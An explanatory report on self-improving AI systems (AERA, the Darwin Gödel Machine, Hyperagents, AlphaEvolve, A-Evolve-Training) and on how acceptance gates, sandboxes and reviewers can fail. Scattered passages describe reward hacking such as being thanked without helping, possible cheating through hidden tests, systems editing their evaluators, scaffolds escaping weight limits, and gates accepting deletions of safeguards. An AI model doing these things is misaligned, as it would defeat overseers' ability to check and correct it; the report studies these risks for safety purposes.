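Most of AERA's later knowledge consists of small models that each link a cause to an effect. Given the cause, a model predicts the effect. If the effect is a goal, the model makes the cause a subgoal. For example, a model might predict that if the hand grabs a cube and moves, the cube's position will change. To move the cube, AERA would first try to grab it.

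AERA learns when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It looks back through recent events, guesses that an earlier one was the cause, and builds new models from these guesses. Nivel and colleagues give the example of finding a bus to Reykjavik University. If two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates both go there, AERA forms a more general rule that ignores the plate. The general and specific rules then compete on later evidence.

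Each model has a reliability score:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model whose only prediction was correct scores just 0.5. After 9 correct predictions out of 10 it scores about 0.82, and after 99 out of 100 about 0.98. A new model therefore has little influence. If a model's score falls below one threshold, its predictions stop affecting the rest of the system, but it keeps making them and its score can recover. If the score falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model. AERA's acceptance gate consists of these thresholds and the evidence from experience.

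No person approves the individual models. An operator cannot control the system directly and can only give it instructions, which it evaluates using its existing knowledge.

### How AERA rations its computing time

A running system has far more possible inferences than it can carry out, so AERA breaks its work into small jobs and continually reorders them. It first gives each piece of information an expected value, which is its urgency multiplied by its likelihood:

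urgency = 1 − (time to its deadline) / (longest time to any deadline + *U*)

*U* is a small constant that keeps the least urgent item from scoring zero. Suppose *U* is one second and AERA has predicted two events, one a second away and the other nine seconds away. Their urgencies are 0.9 and 0.1. If the first has a likelihood of 0.5 and the second 0.9, their expected values are 0.45 and 0.09, so AERA attends to the nearer event first even though it is less certain. AERA then multiplies each expected value by the usefulness of the model that would process the information. That usefulness depends on the goals the system is pursuing.

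Jobs that keep losing this competition eventually disappear. When computing power is scarce, AERA concentrates on its most valuable goals, and when it has power to spare, it considers more speculative ones. Better models improve these choices, which helps direct learning towards events that matter to the system's goals.

### Which parts of AERA stay fixed

The designers impose two kinds of boundary. The mission sets the goals AERA must pursue and the constraints it must respect, and the architecture puts some parts of the program out of its reach. In practice, the division is as follows:

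| Part | What AERA can do to it |
|---|---|
| Drives and the management of motivations | It cannot rewrite them, but it can lower the priority of some drives when overloaded |
| The executive, which runs models, schedules jobs and contains the learning algorithms | It cannot rewrite it, but it can adjust some settings, including the thresholds for dropping models |
| Learned models and the patterns they use | It can add and delete them freely |

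The exceptions in the first two rows weaken the boundaries. A system that cannot delete a safety constraint but can give it a very low priority may behave as if the constraint were gone. Changing the thresholds also changes how strict the acceptance gate is. Nivel and colleagues intended these controls for times when the system has too much to do. They had implemented this self-control but did not use it in their experiments, so its effect on the constraints remained untested.

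Because AERA's learning algorithms are fixed, it mostly does what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement. But its knowledge affects what it learns next, so the process is somewhat recursive. The Gödel machine could replace its learning algorithms if it ever found the necessary proof.

### Learning to hold an interview by watching people

Nivel and colleagues tested AERA with a system called S1, which observed two people talking in a simulated videoconference. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and each person saw the other as an animated figure across a table with objects on it. S1 received their movements, recognised words and tone of voice in real time. It then had to take either person's place and carry on the conversation as that person had.

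In the first experiment, an interviewer told the other person to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them elsewhere. The seed gave S1 basic commands such as grabbing and pointing, some categories for what it perceived, and top-level goals. One was to please the interviewer, which the designers defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, and then made no errors in either role. It had learned to take turns, to point when saying "there", and to use "it" for an object mentioned earlier.

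The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with six objects such as a glass bottle and a newspaper. It used a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 received no grammar. After about 20 hours of observation and 8,000 turns, it again made no errors in word order, answers, gestures or timing. In one session the person playing the interviewee deliberately gave long answers, which S1 had not seen before. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, so it interrupted, as it had seen a human interviewer do near the time limit.

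This was an impressive result for 2013, especially given how little the system knew at the start. But S1 talked with a person it had already observed, and in the first experiment both people were developers of the system. The team expected the skills to carry over to other people but did not test this. They judged errors by inspecting videos and compared the timing of the conversations statistically. The second task took 480 times as much observation as the first, although it was still a conversation about a few objects on a table.

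S1 could learn only from what it observed. It had trouble with hidden causes and could not devise experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. Nivel and colleagues said it was too early to know whether the approach would scale to harder problems. The experiments are also poor evidence about safety, because nothing in them gave S1 a reason to bypass its constraints.

### Steunebrink's case for teaching instead of proof

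Steunebrink, who had worked on both designs, came to prefer AERA's approach. *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016) reports his worry that proof-based methods put too much responsibility on designers and too much faith in the proof. Designers cannot fully describe the world or foresee every environment the system will enter. If the system meets something outside their description, the proof may no longer apply. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) lists two further objections from Steunebrink's research proposal: the self-trust problem and the difficulty of finding rewrites worth proving.

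Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, proposed a wider class of systems based on AERA, called experience-based AI. They argued that researchers studying self-improvement had concentrated on whether an agent could prove a change safe and had neglected how it would come up with the change. Although Schmidhuber had invented the Gödel machine, they were also sceptical of proofs, because a system might optimise itself perfectly for a flawed utility function.

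In a January 2017 talk, Steunebrink said that self-modifications should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system does not have to reason about a change in advance, because later experience confirms it or counts against it. Teachers would raise the system in stages and test whether it understood its constraints. According to Davey, they would use the results to decide whether to continue, teach the material again or redesign the system. People would approve each stage of its education, but still not the individual changes.

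Steunebrink also argued that the system's values must become stable before it can prevent people, by force or persuasion, from switching it off, because after that only the system could control itself. The plan therefore needs, by then, a test that can distinguish a system that has adopted its teachers' values from one that has only learned to pass the test. In 2016 Steunebrink and his co-authors were still working towards one.

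Some of his criticism of proofs also applies to systems that learn from experience. AERA's designers also have to describe what they want, and they translated "pleasing the interviewer" into "the interviewer says thank you". A more capable system might find ways to get thanked without being helpful, much as one of Eurisko's rules raised its score by taking credit for other rules' discoveries. Experience would not correct this, because every "thank you" would confirm the models that produced it.

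### What each limit protects against

The Gödel machine's proof requirement protects against changes that would make the machine worse at its stated goal, even if the damage would appear only many rewrites later. Tests of past performance cannot rule out such damage. But the protection depends on the axioms and the goal being right. Because an accepted rewrite can replace nearly the whole program at once, designers who had made a mistake might have no chance to notice it between one version and the next.

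AERA's small steps protect against sudden wholesale change. A faulty model starts with little influence, and the system can remove it without disturbing the rest. Nivel and colleagues concluded that AERA needs no safeguard against destructive rewriting, though they accepted that a deceptive environment could make its changes useless. Their confidence seems reasonable for a system holding a conversation about recycling but less so for one running a power grid, where one wrong prediction could cause a blackout before the model's score fell and AERA deleted it.

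The fixed drives protect against a system rewriting its goals during ordinary learning, but not against it finding a way around the program. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* acknowledges that careful implementation cannot stop a system from bypassing a drive by altering its own hardware. This is one reason its authors wanted to test whether the system understood and valued its constraints.

Neither design sets a maximum speed. A Gödel machine that found the right proofs could improve as fast as its hardware allowed. AERA has to wait for events to confirm or refute its models, and when it learns from people, those events happen at human speed. In a simulated world that ran a thousand times faster, 20 hours of observation would take 72 seconds if AERA had enough computing power to keep up.

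## The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve: language-model systems that may change only some parts

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a test. Their system edits its own code, then runs the new version on a programming benchmark to see whether it is better. It can change much less than Schmidhuber's design can. It can edit the scaffold around a language model, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, or the procedure that decides which versions to develop further.

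### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

The first version is a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The system then goes through the same cycle 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
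3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a total of 200.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

This is the procedure for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. The acceptance gate is lenient, and about half of the children passed it. The benchmark score matters more in the first step, because it affects how often a version becomes a parent. If a version solves a share *α* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

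1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

The first factor favours versions with high scores, and the second favours versions that the system has explored less. A version that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A version that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it.

Zhang and colleagues kept weak versions because a change that hurts performance at first may later lead to a better version. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

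A human engineer might have made these changes. The original agent could only overwrite a whole file, but a descendant could replace a single passage. Later versions attempted a task several times and had a language model choose the best attempt.

### Where the gains came from

After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search tested agents on only 50 of the Polyglot tasks, and the best agent scored 38% on that sample. Its lower score on the full benchmark suggests that some of the apparent gain came from selecting agents that happened to suit the sample.

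Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best version so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

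Comparing the full system with a run in which the starting agent makes every change shows how much the system gains from improving its own ability to improve. Agents still got better in that run, but the agent editing them stayed the same. The run gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the full system's 30, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. So more than half of the gain came from ordinary optimisation, and the rest seems to have come from better editors producing better children. The full system also produced a higher share of children that could still edit code, 51% compared with 33% in the run with the fixed editor.

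Removing the archive hurt performance much more. A program can therefore rewrite itself freely and still improve very little if it always builds on its latest attempt. People designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the system cannot change either.

The comparison on SWE-bench is not quite fair, because some of the full system's advantage may come from spending more. One run of it took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about $5 on Polyglot, compared with $350 on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, and the average score was 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result on the sample was not due to luck.

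Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements depended on the particular language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% when they swapped in OpenAI's o3-mini, against 23% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the starting agent by only 1.3 points when run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise. The second is weak evidence, and that agent may mostly have learned to work around o3-mini's faults.

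Ren and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes the search by guiding it with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This comes closer to rewarding the ability to improve. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a task.

### What people controlled

The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the computer outside it, and each run had a strict time limit. People monitored the scores and code changes, but nobody had to approve a change before it took effect. The archive recorded the ancestry of every version so that people could trace a change or undo it.

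Some variants raised their score without doing the task it was meant to measure. When diagnosing a failure, o1 also saw the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could have cheated by proposing to build the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues read through the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

"Darwin Gödel Machine" concluded that the work was safe partly because of the sandbox and partly because the language models of the time were limited. The second reason stops holding as models improve. The sandbox can still be used, but it will have to contain more capable programs.

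### Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the instructions that o1 follows when it turns a failed task into a proposal. People wrote these instructions for improving a coding agent. They work on coding benchmarks because an agent that becomes better at programming also becomes better at reprogramming itself, whereas becoming better at writing poetry would not help it do that.

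*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first released in March 2026 and revised in November) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The first meta agent gets little guidance beyond an instruction to modify any part of the code. The language model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of rounds stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stays fixed, except in one side experiment.

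The extra freedom gave Hyperagents no advantage in programming. They rose from 14% to 34% on the Polyglot sample, slightly less than the Darwin Gödel Machine had achieved in the same number of rounds, but they did so without instructions designed for coding.

The difference was larger on other tasks. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The best hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 71% on papers they had not seen, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of zero, though it reached 59% after people rewrote its instructions for the new tasks. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation for the hyperagents' 12-point lead over this customised version. The safest interpretation is that hyperagents worked out for themselves roughly what human engineers would otherwise have supplied.

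The starting agent scored zero on this task only because it did not give its answers in the required format, so the improvement looks larger than it was.

Several meta agents built themselves a memory. In one run, the meta agent noted that one version was right 63% of the time but rejected too many good papers, and that a later version was better balanced, with 61% accuracy. It then softened the criteria too much, and the resulting version accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time. The meta agent recorded this problem and gave the next version explicit grounds for rejection.

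#### Whether the improver improved

Zhang and colleagues tested the meta agents separately from the task agents. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and on a robot-training task, froze their meta agents, and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a good grader of mathematics-olympiad solutions, a task none of them had worked on before. The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of zero, and the evolved ones 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving only the evolved meta agent to the new task gave 0.62, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.10.

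This is good evidence of what Yampolskiy called strong self-improvement, at least on a small scale.

The advantage seems to have been mostly speed. In a longer experiment of 200 rounds, the meta agents could keep changing. Those that started with the evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Here too the starting grader scored zero because of its answer format, so a meta agent could make a large gain with a simple fix to the format.

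Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may have caused this, and they state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In the side experiment, they let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the editable rule and 0.53 with the rule that people had written. The differences were not statistically significant, and the experiment gave no evidence that the system could write a better rule than its designers.

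#### The safety discussion

The hyperagents ran in sandboxes without general access to outside networks and with limits on time, memory and computing power. Zhang and colleagues published the logs and hid the final test tasks from the agents. They point out that hiding the tests prevents leaks but does not stop an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the scores it sees during the search.

They worry most that such systems could change faster than people can inspect them, and that the present safeguards might become impractical as the systems grow more capable. They also warn about biased benchmarks. A hyperagent that learns to predict past decisions on papers will learn the reviewers' prejudices as well as their standards.

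Zhang and colleagues say they keep the evaluator and the outer search procedure fixed partly for safety, but they also list letting hyperagents modify both as a promising next step. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a system that can edit its evaluator can raise its score without improving. The paper makes any such step conditional on resolving the safety problems, but it does not explain how to resolve this one.

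### AlphaEvolve: searching for better programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which also appeared in May 2025, instead improves whatever program a user gives it, and this is usually not part of AlphaEvolve itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how its search works.

The user supplies a starting program and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve takes a promising program from its database and prompts a language model to change it, including other earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. It then applies the change, runs the evaluation and stores the result. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produces many ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one. AlphaEvolve runs quick tests first so that bad programs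 use little computing time. A thorough evaluation of one program can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.

The method works only where a computer can score the result, but it can use language models that are often wrong because the scoring filters out their failures. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. No one had improved on 49 for this case in 56 years, and anyone can check the new procedure exactly.

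Google used AlphaEvolve to improve some of the programs in Google's own AI infrastructure. The public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025), reports that the system found a better way of assigning work to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that a chip runs over and over, by 23%. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training, and the speedup cut training time by 1%. The search took days, where expert engineers would have needed weeks.

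AlphaEvolve uses Gemini as its language model, so it can become more effective by helping to train a better Gemini. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger language models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, gained nothing from larger ones. But AlphaEvolve doesn't install any changes in itself. Google's engineers choose the problems, write the evaluations and train the next model.

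### What repeated 1% savings amount to

Suppose that every round of this loop cuts the remaining training time by another 1%. After ten rounds, the time is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

of what it was, a saving of 9.6%. The same computers could then do about 10.6% more training in the same time. Halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

Each round is also slow. In a podcast accompanying the announcement, AlphaEvolve's developers called the rate of improvement moderate and said the process still took months. If a round takes three months, ten rounds take two and a half years, and the 1% loop would make training 1.1 times as efficient in that time. All sources of progress together would make it almost 16 times as efficient, at the threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

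Ten such savings could not all come from the same kernel either. If making it 23% faster saved only 1% of the training time, the kernel must have originally taken up about 5% of that time. Cutting its running time to zero would save only that 5%, so AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other parts to improve.

These figures would underestimate the loop if AlphaEvolve improved many parts at once, and Google has been using it more widely. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update from Google DeepMind, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. Finding better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data) took AlphaEvolve two days, when it had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it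 doesn't show whether the loop has become stronger.

The searches take days, but preparing them can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months refining their goals, and attributes this to constraints they discovered only when they saw the early results. When a search takes two days and specifying the problem takes months, a faster search hardly shortens the whole cycle.

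### A-Evolve-Training: four rounds of changes to training

The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AlphaEvolve do not change their language models' weights. A-Evolve-Training, built by researchers at Amazon, produces new weights through post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial general training. Its 30-billion-weight model nearly matched the best human entry in a contest on reasoning puzzles. Shi, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *A-Evolve-Training* how they divided the system into parts that could change and parts that could not.

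At the start of each round, eight identical coding agents each receive a copy of the same workspace, which people checked in advance. It contains the base model and the code for preparing data, training and evaluation. One agent trains the model without changes to show how much results vary by chance. Each of the other seven tries a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data. Another agent summarises the results, and a "meta agent" rewrites the research plan for the next round under rules that it can read but not edit.

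Each new round starts from the original workspace with the model's weights reset, even if an agent has produced a much better model. Only the research plan carries over, with its recommended settings and list of dead ends, so the improvements accumulate as knowledge about how to train the model.

Shi and colleagues adopted this restriction because their first design failed. It used specialised agents that built on each other's intermediate results, as a human team would. Accidental variations accumulated alongside the intended changes, and nobody could tell which change had helped. Narrowing the scope made the system work better and also made it easier to control.

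The agents could measure their progress with an internal test or with the contest's public leaderboard. The two scores rose together at first and then separated:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3 the agents found ways to do much better on equation puzzles, the weakest area in the internal test, but their leaderboard score hardly changed. The meta agent then asked instead for changes that would help on the leaderboard, even if they lowered the internal score. In round 4 the internal score fell and the leaderboard score rose.

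Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That seems generous, since the fixed rules already required the meta agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agent applied those rules sensibly, which is useful, but people had supplied the standard that exposed the problem.

The system also checked the leaderboard between rounds, so the final 0.86 is partly a result of selecting for that score and not a fully independent test. The result comes from one run on one contest. Shi and colleagues have since used the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but they had no human results for comparison and claim only that the process ran to completion.

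A-Evolve-Training is not yet recursive in Good's sense, because the newly trained model does not become one of the eight agents. The research plan improves, which may make the next round more productive, but the agents that carry it out stay the same. Each trial is a full training run that can take weeks, so the system cannot try thousands of ideas as AlphaEvolve does.

### Whether fixed weights keep the process bounded

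A system that cannot retrain its model can only change the tools around it, which might seem to limit how far it can improve. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that returns diminish if the set of changes a system can reach stays fixed, but may not diminish if that set keeps growing. They call this the "stationarity dichotomy".

The mathematics is short. Let *V* be the quality of the system's work, on a scale that cannot go above a ceiling *B*, and let *η*ₜ be the gain in round *t*. All the gains together cannot exceed the room available at the start:

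*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*₀

On a benchmark with a maximum score, the gains must shrink towards zero if the process goes on indefinitely. A system that started at 0.2 and gained 0.01 in every round would reach the maximum of 1 after 80 rounds, and its score could not rise further. Gains of at least some fixed amount in every round can continue indefinitely only on a scale without a maximum. They also require a growing set of reachable changes, but that growth does not guarantee them, because the new changes may be worth less and less.

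To apply this to a frozen model, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions:

- **The scaffold can extend what the system can reach.** For example, an agent might write a tool for testing code in isolation and then make repairs that it previously had no way to check.
- **The weights set an ultimate ceiling.** No scaffold that the model can build will take its work beyond a certain quality, which depends on the weights.

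If both are true, the system must eventually level off, and it can go further only with new weights or a new model design. But the result does not show how high the limit is or how many rounds it takes to reach it. The gains also don't have to shrink steadily. A system could improve by a fraction of a point for 40 rounds, then write a tool that adds 30 points at once, and still satisfy the inequality. Freezing the weights therefore gives no assurance about how the system improves before it reaches the limit.

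*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a system that revised the scaffold around a Qwen model over 13 rounds while the model's 4 billion weights stayed fixed. On 48 development tasks, the score rose from 15.6% to 20.4%, then 22.1%, then 22.5%. The judge rejected every change proposed in the next two rounds, but a later version scored 30.5%. Three of the four most important changes were to the tools, in rounds 6, 8 and 13.

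That experiment also shows how uncertain such curves are. When the researchers doubled the amount of text the model could take in at once, the same scaffold scored 26.9% instead of 30.5%, a larger change than some rounds of self-improvement produced.

#### What could break the second assumption

The weights may not set a ceiling after all. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes ordinary Python, so it could in principle write a program that trains another model. A scaffold with network access could also pass difficult work to a stronger model. In either case the original weights would still be frozen, but they would no longer usefully limit the system. The second assumption is therefore reasonable only if something else prevents the scaffold from training or calling other models. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the sandbox, the time limits and the cost of training prevented this.

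The ceiling also moves whenever a developer installs a better model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the original scaffold of the Darwin Gödel Machine, it solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks, about the same as the older model. In the evolved scaffold, it solved 59.5% with no further self-modification. A company that replaces its model every few months therefore cannot rely on a limit that applies to each model separately.

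Running more copies does not raise the ceiling in the same way. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues show that choosing the best of several agents' answers reaches the best single agent's ceiling sooner but does not exceed it. They had expected it could exceed it until a proof-checking program found a counterexample. A majority vote can do better if the agents fail on different tasks. In their test, 30 agents using models from one family tended to fail on the same tasks, and a majority got 23 of the 55 tasks wrong.

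#### How well the evidence fits

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had agents revise their own repairs to 55 software bugs over four rounds, and the gain from each round shrank towards zero. They also found that in 401 real programming sessions in which people worked with AI, the changes to the code became steadily smaller. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed showed the same pattern, so changes may simply get smaller as a program nears completion, regardless of which changes are reachable.

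They acknowledge that they cannot measure that set directly, and they propose an experiment to test their idea, though they did not run it. Researchers would keep one model fixed, add abilities to its scaffold one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve given many attempts. If the number of solvable tasks rises, the scaffold has enabled the agent to solve more tasks, not just to reach the same solutions sooner.

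The earlier systems offer partial evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving after the version with an unchanging editor had begun to stall, as one would expect if better scaffolds make further changes possible. Hyperagents could change more of themselves than the Darwin Gödel Machine could, but still levelled off within a few hundred rounds. A limit set by the model's weights could explain this plateau, but a fixed set of tasks that leaves less and less to improve could explain it equally well.

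Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. This is sound advice even if their hypothesis is wrong, because the 30-point gain on SWE-bench came without any change to the weights. An auditor who re-tested the system only after retraining would have missed that gain.

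## What automatic tests and human reviewers can guarantee

Auditing every change helps only if the audit separates good changes from bad ones. However much designers let a system modify itself, it depends on its acceptance gate to keep harmful changes out. Three papers from 2026 examine how reliably an automatic gate does this, and studies of programmers who supervise AI agents give some idea of whether human reviewers do better.

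### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

An ideal gate would be sound, never accepting a change that fails to improve the system, and complete, never rejecting a real improvement. A gate can be sound simply by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can have both properties in the general case.

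The proof treats an agent as a computer program and counts it as good if it eventually stops and outputs 1. Suppose the present program outputs 0, and someone claims to have a perfect gate, one that accepts every improvement and rejects every other change. There must then be a new program that runs this gate on its own code, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. In the first case the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement, and in the second it has rejected an improvement.

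Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide every non-trivial question about what other programs do. They also show that letting the gate make random choices does not help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad case harder to construct, but the case still exists. No search can be guaranteed to find an improvement whenever the proposals contain one.

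The result assumes that programs may run for any length of time and that the gate must be right about all of them. Real systems set time limits and consider a finite number of candidates. A gate can then run every candidate up to the limit and compare the scores, which makes it sound and complete with respect to those scores. The theorem therefore does not show that any particular system will fail. It does help explain why the Gödel machine's strictness is a drawback, because any gate that requires a proof must miss infinitely many real improvements.

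### A score that rises while quality falls

The guarantee under a time limit covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the score and lower the true quality. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Round | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
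| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The true score counts every correct answer, however long it takes. Each change makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong, so a gate based only on the test score accepts all five changes. None of them is an attempt to deceive the gate.

The example is artificial, and users who need quick answers might prefer the final version. But any quality that a test leaves out can be lost in the same way. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit. That would reveal the loss in this example, but not a loss of security if neither version of the test measured security.

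### How small risks add up

An error rate that is tolerable for one change may be intolerable for a long series. If each round carries an independent 1% chance of accepting a harmful change, the chance of accepting at least one in 100 rounds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. After 500 rounds it is above 99%. The total risk stays small only if the risk per round keeps falling. If it is 0.01/*n*² in round *n*, the total over any number of rounds cannot exceed

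0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0164

which is below 1.7%. To achieve this, the gate has to become much stricter. By round 100, the chance of accepting a harmful change must be one in a million.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asked whether a gate can keep the total risk finite and still accept useful changes without end. He proved that this is impossible under three conditions:

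- The gate is a classifier, which judges a change by its measurable features, and safe and harmful changes overlap so much that no feature marks a change as certainly safe.
- The mix of proposed changes stays the same from round to round.
- The permitted risk falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1, as 0.01/*n*² does.

Because of the overlap, a gate that tightens its standard to accept fewer harmful changes also accepts fewer safe ones. If *δ* is the share of harmful changes it accepts, the share of safe changes it accepts is at most *C* × *δ*ᵝ, where *C* and *β* depend on the overlap and *β* is between 0 and 1. When *δ* falls fast enough, the total number of safe changes accepted over all rounds is also finite.

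Scrivens considers a case where safe and harmful changes both follow a bell curve, with averages one standard deviation apart. Even the best possible gate that accepts 1% of harmful changes then accepts only about 9% of safe ones. Under the 0.01/*n*² schedule, the gate would on average accept less than one safe change in total, even if every proposal were safe and the process never ended. With a much looser budget, in which the risks add up to 1 over a million rounds, it would accept about 87 safe changes.

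Designers may escape the result by finding a feature that separates safe from harmful changes perfectly, or by allowing only changes from a region they have already verified. The proof also may not cover changes drawn from a finite set. A risk that falls more slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), can in principle satisfy both requirements, though the number of accepted changes would still grow very slowly. For a run of 100 changes or fewer, a classifier may be good enough.

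As a way out, Scrivens emphasises proving that a change is safe instead of classifying it. Suppose engineers have verified that a robot stays at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle, and that changing its settings by one unit moves its path by at most 2 centimetres. Any change of less than five units is then safe. A gate that accepts only such changes never accepts a harmful one, and can keep accepting safe ones forever.

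But Scrivens counts every accepted safe change as useful. A system could meet both of his requirements by making endless tiny adjustments near its starting point without getting much better. To go further, it would need a newly verified starting point. The guarantee also depends on the 2-centimetre figure and on the list of situations the engineers checked.

In a test on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens estimated the corresponding figure instead of proving it. A change counted as safe if a standard measure of the model's prediction error stayed below twice its original value. All 50 sampled changes within the permitted distance were safe. The gate would have rejected the 100 changes outside that distance, although 92 of them were also safe.

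### Safeguards that disappear without affecting the score

If several safeguards prevent the same harm, a test may not detect the removal of one. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) therefore studied whether acceptance gates would let such safeguards disappear from an agent's scaffold. It used two simulated settings, and the agent in each had four written safeguards. In one, an assistant had to avoid using another person's login details. In the other, an agent cleaning up a computer service had to avoid deleting data still in use.

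So and colleagues measured the harm under all 16 combinations of safeguards, then ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of the loops, they proposed deleting one safeguard in every round and recorded whether the gate accepted the deletion. The experiment therefore measures how gates respond to deletions, not how often an agent would propose them.

In the login setting, a rule that accepted any higher score on a batch of 40 tasks left the agent unprotected in five of six runs, while a rule that required a statistically significant gain did so in none. Most of the accepted deletions had coincided with a lucky score. The gates were unlikely to detect the danger. The batches for the 32 accepted deletions that left enough protection in place included 114 tasks on which the agent could have done harm, and none showed any new harm.

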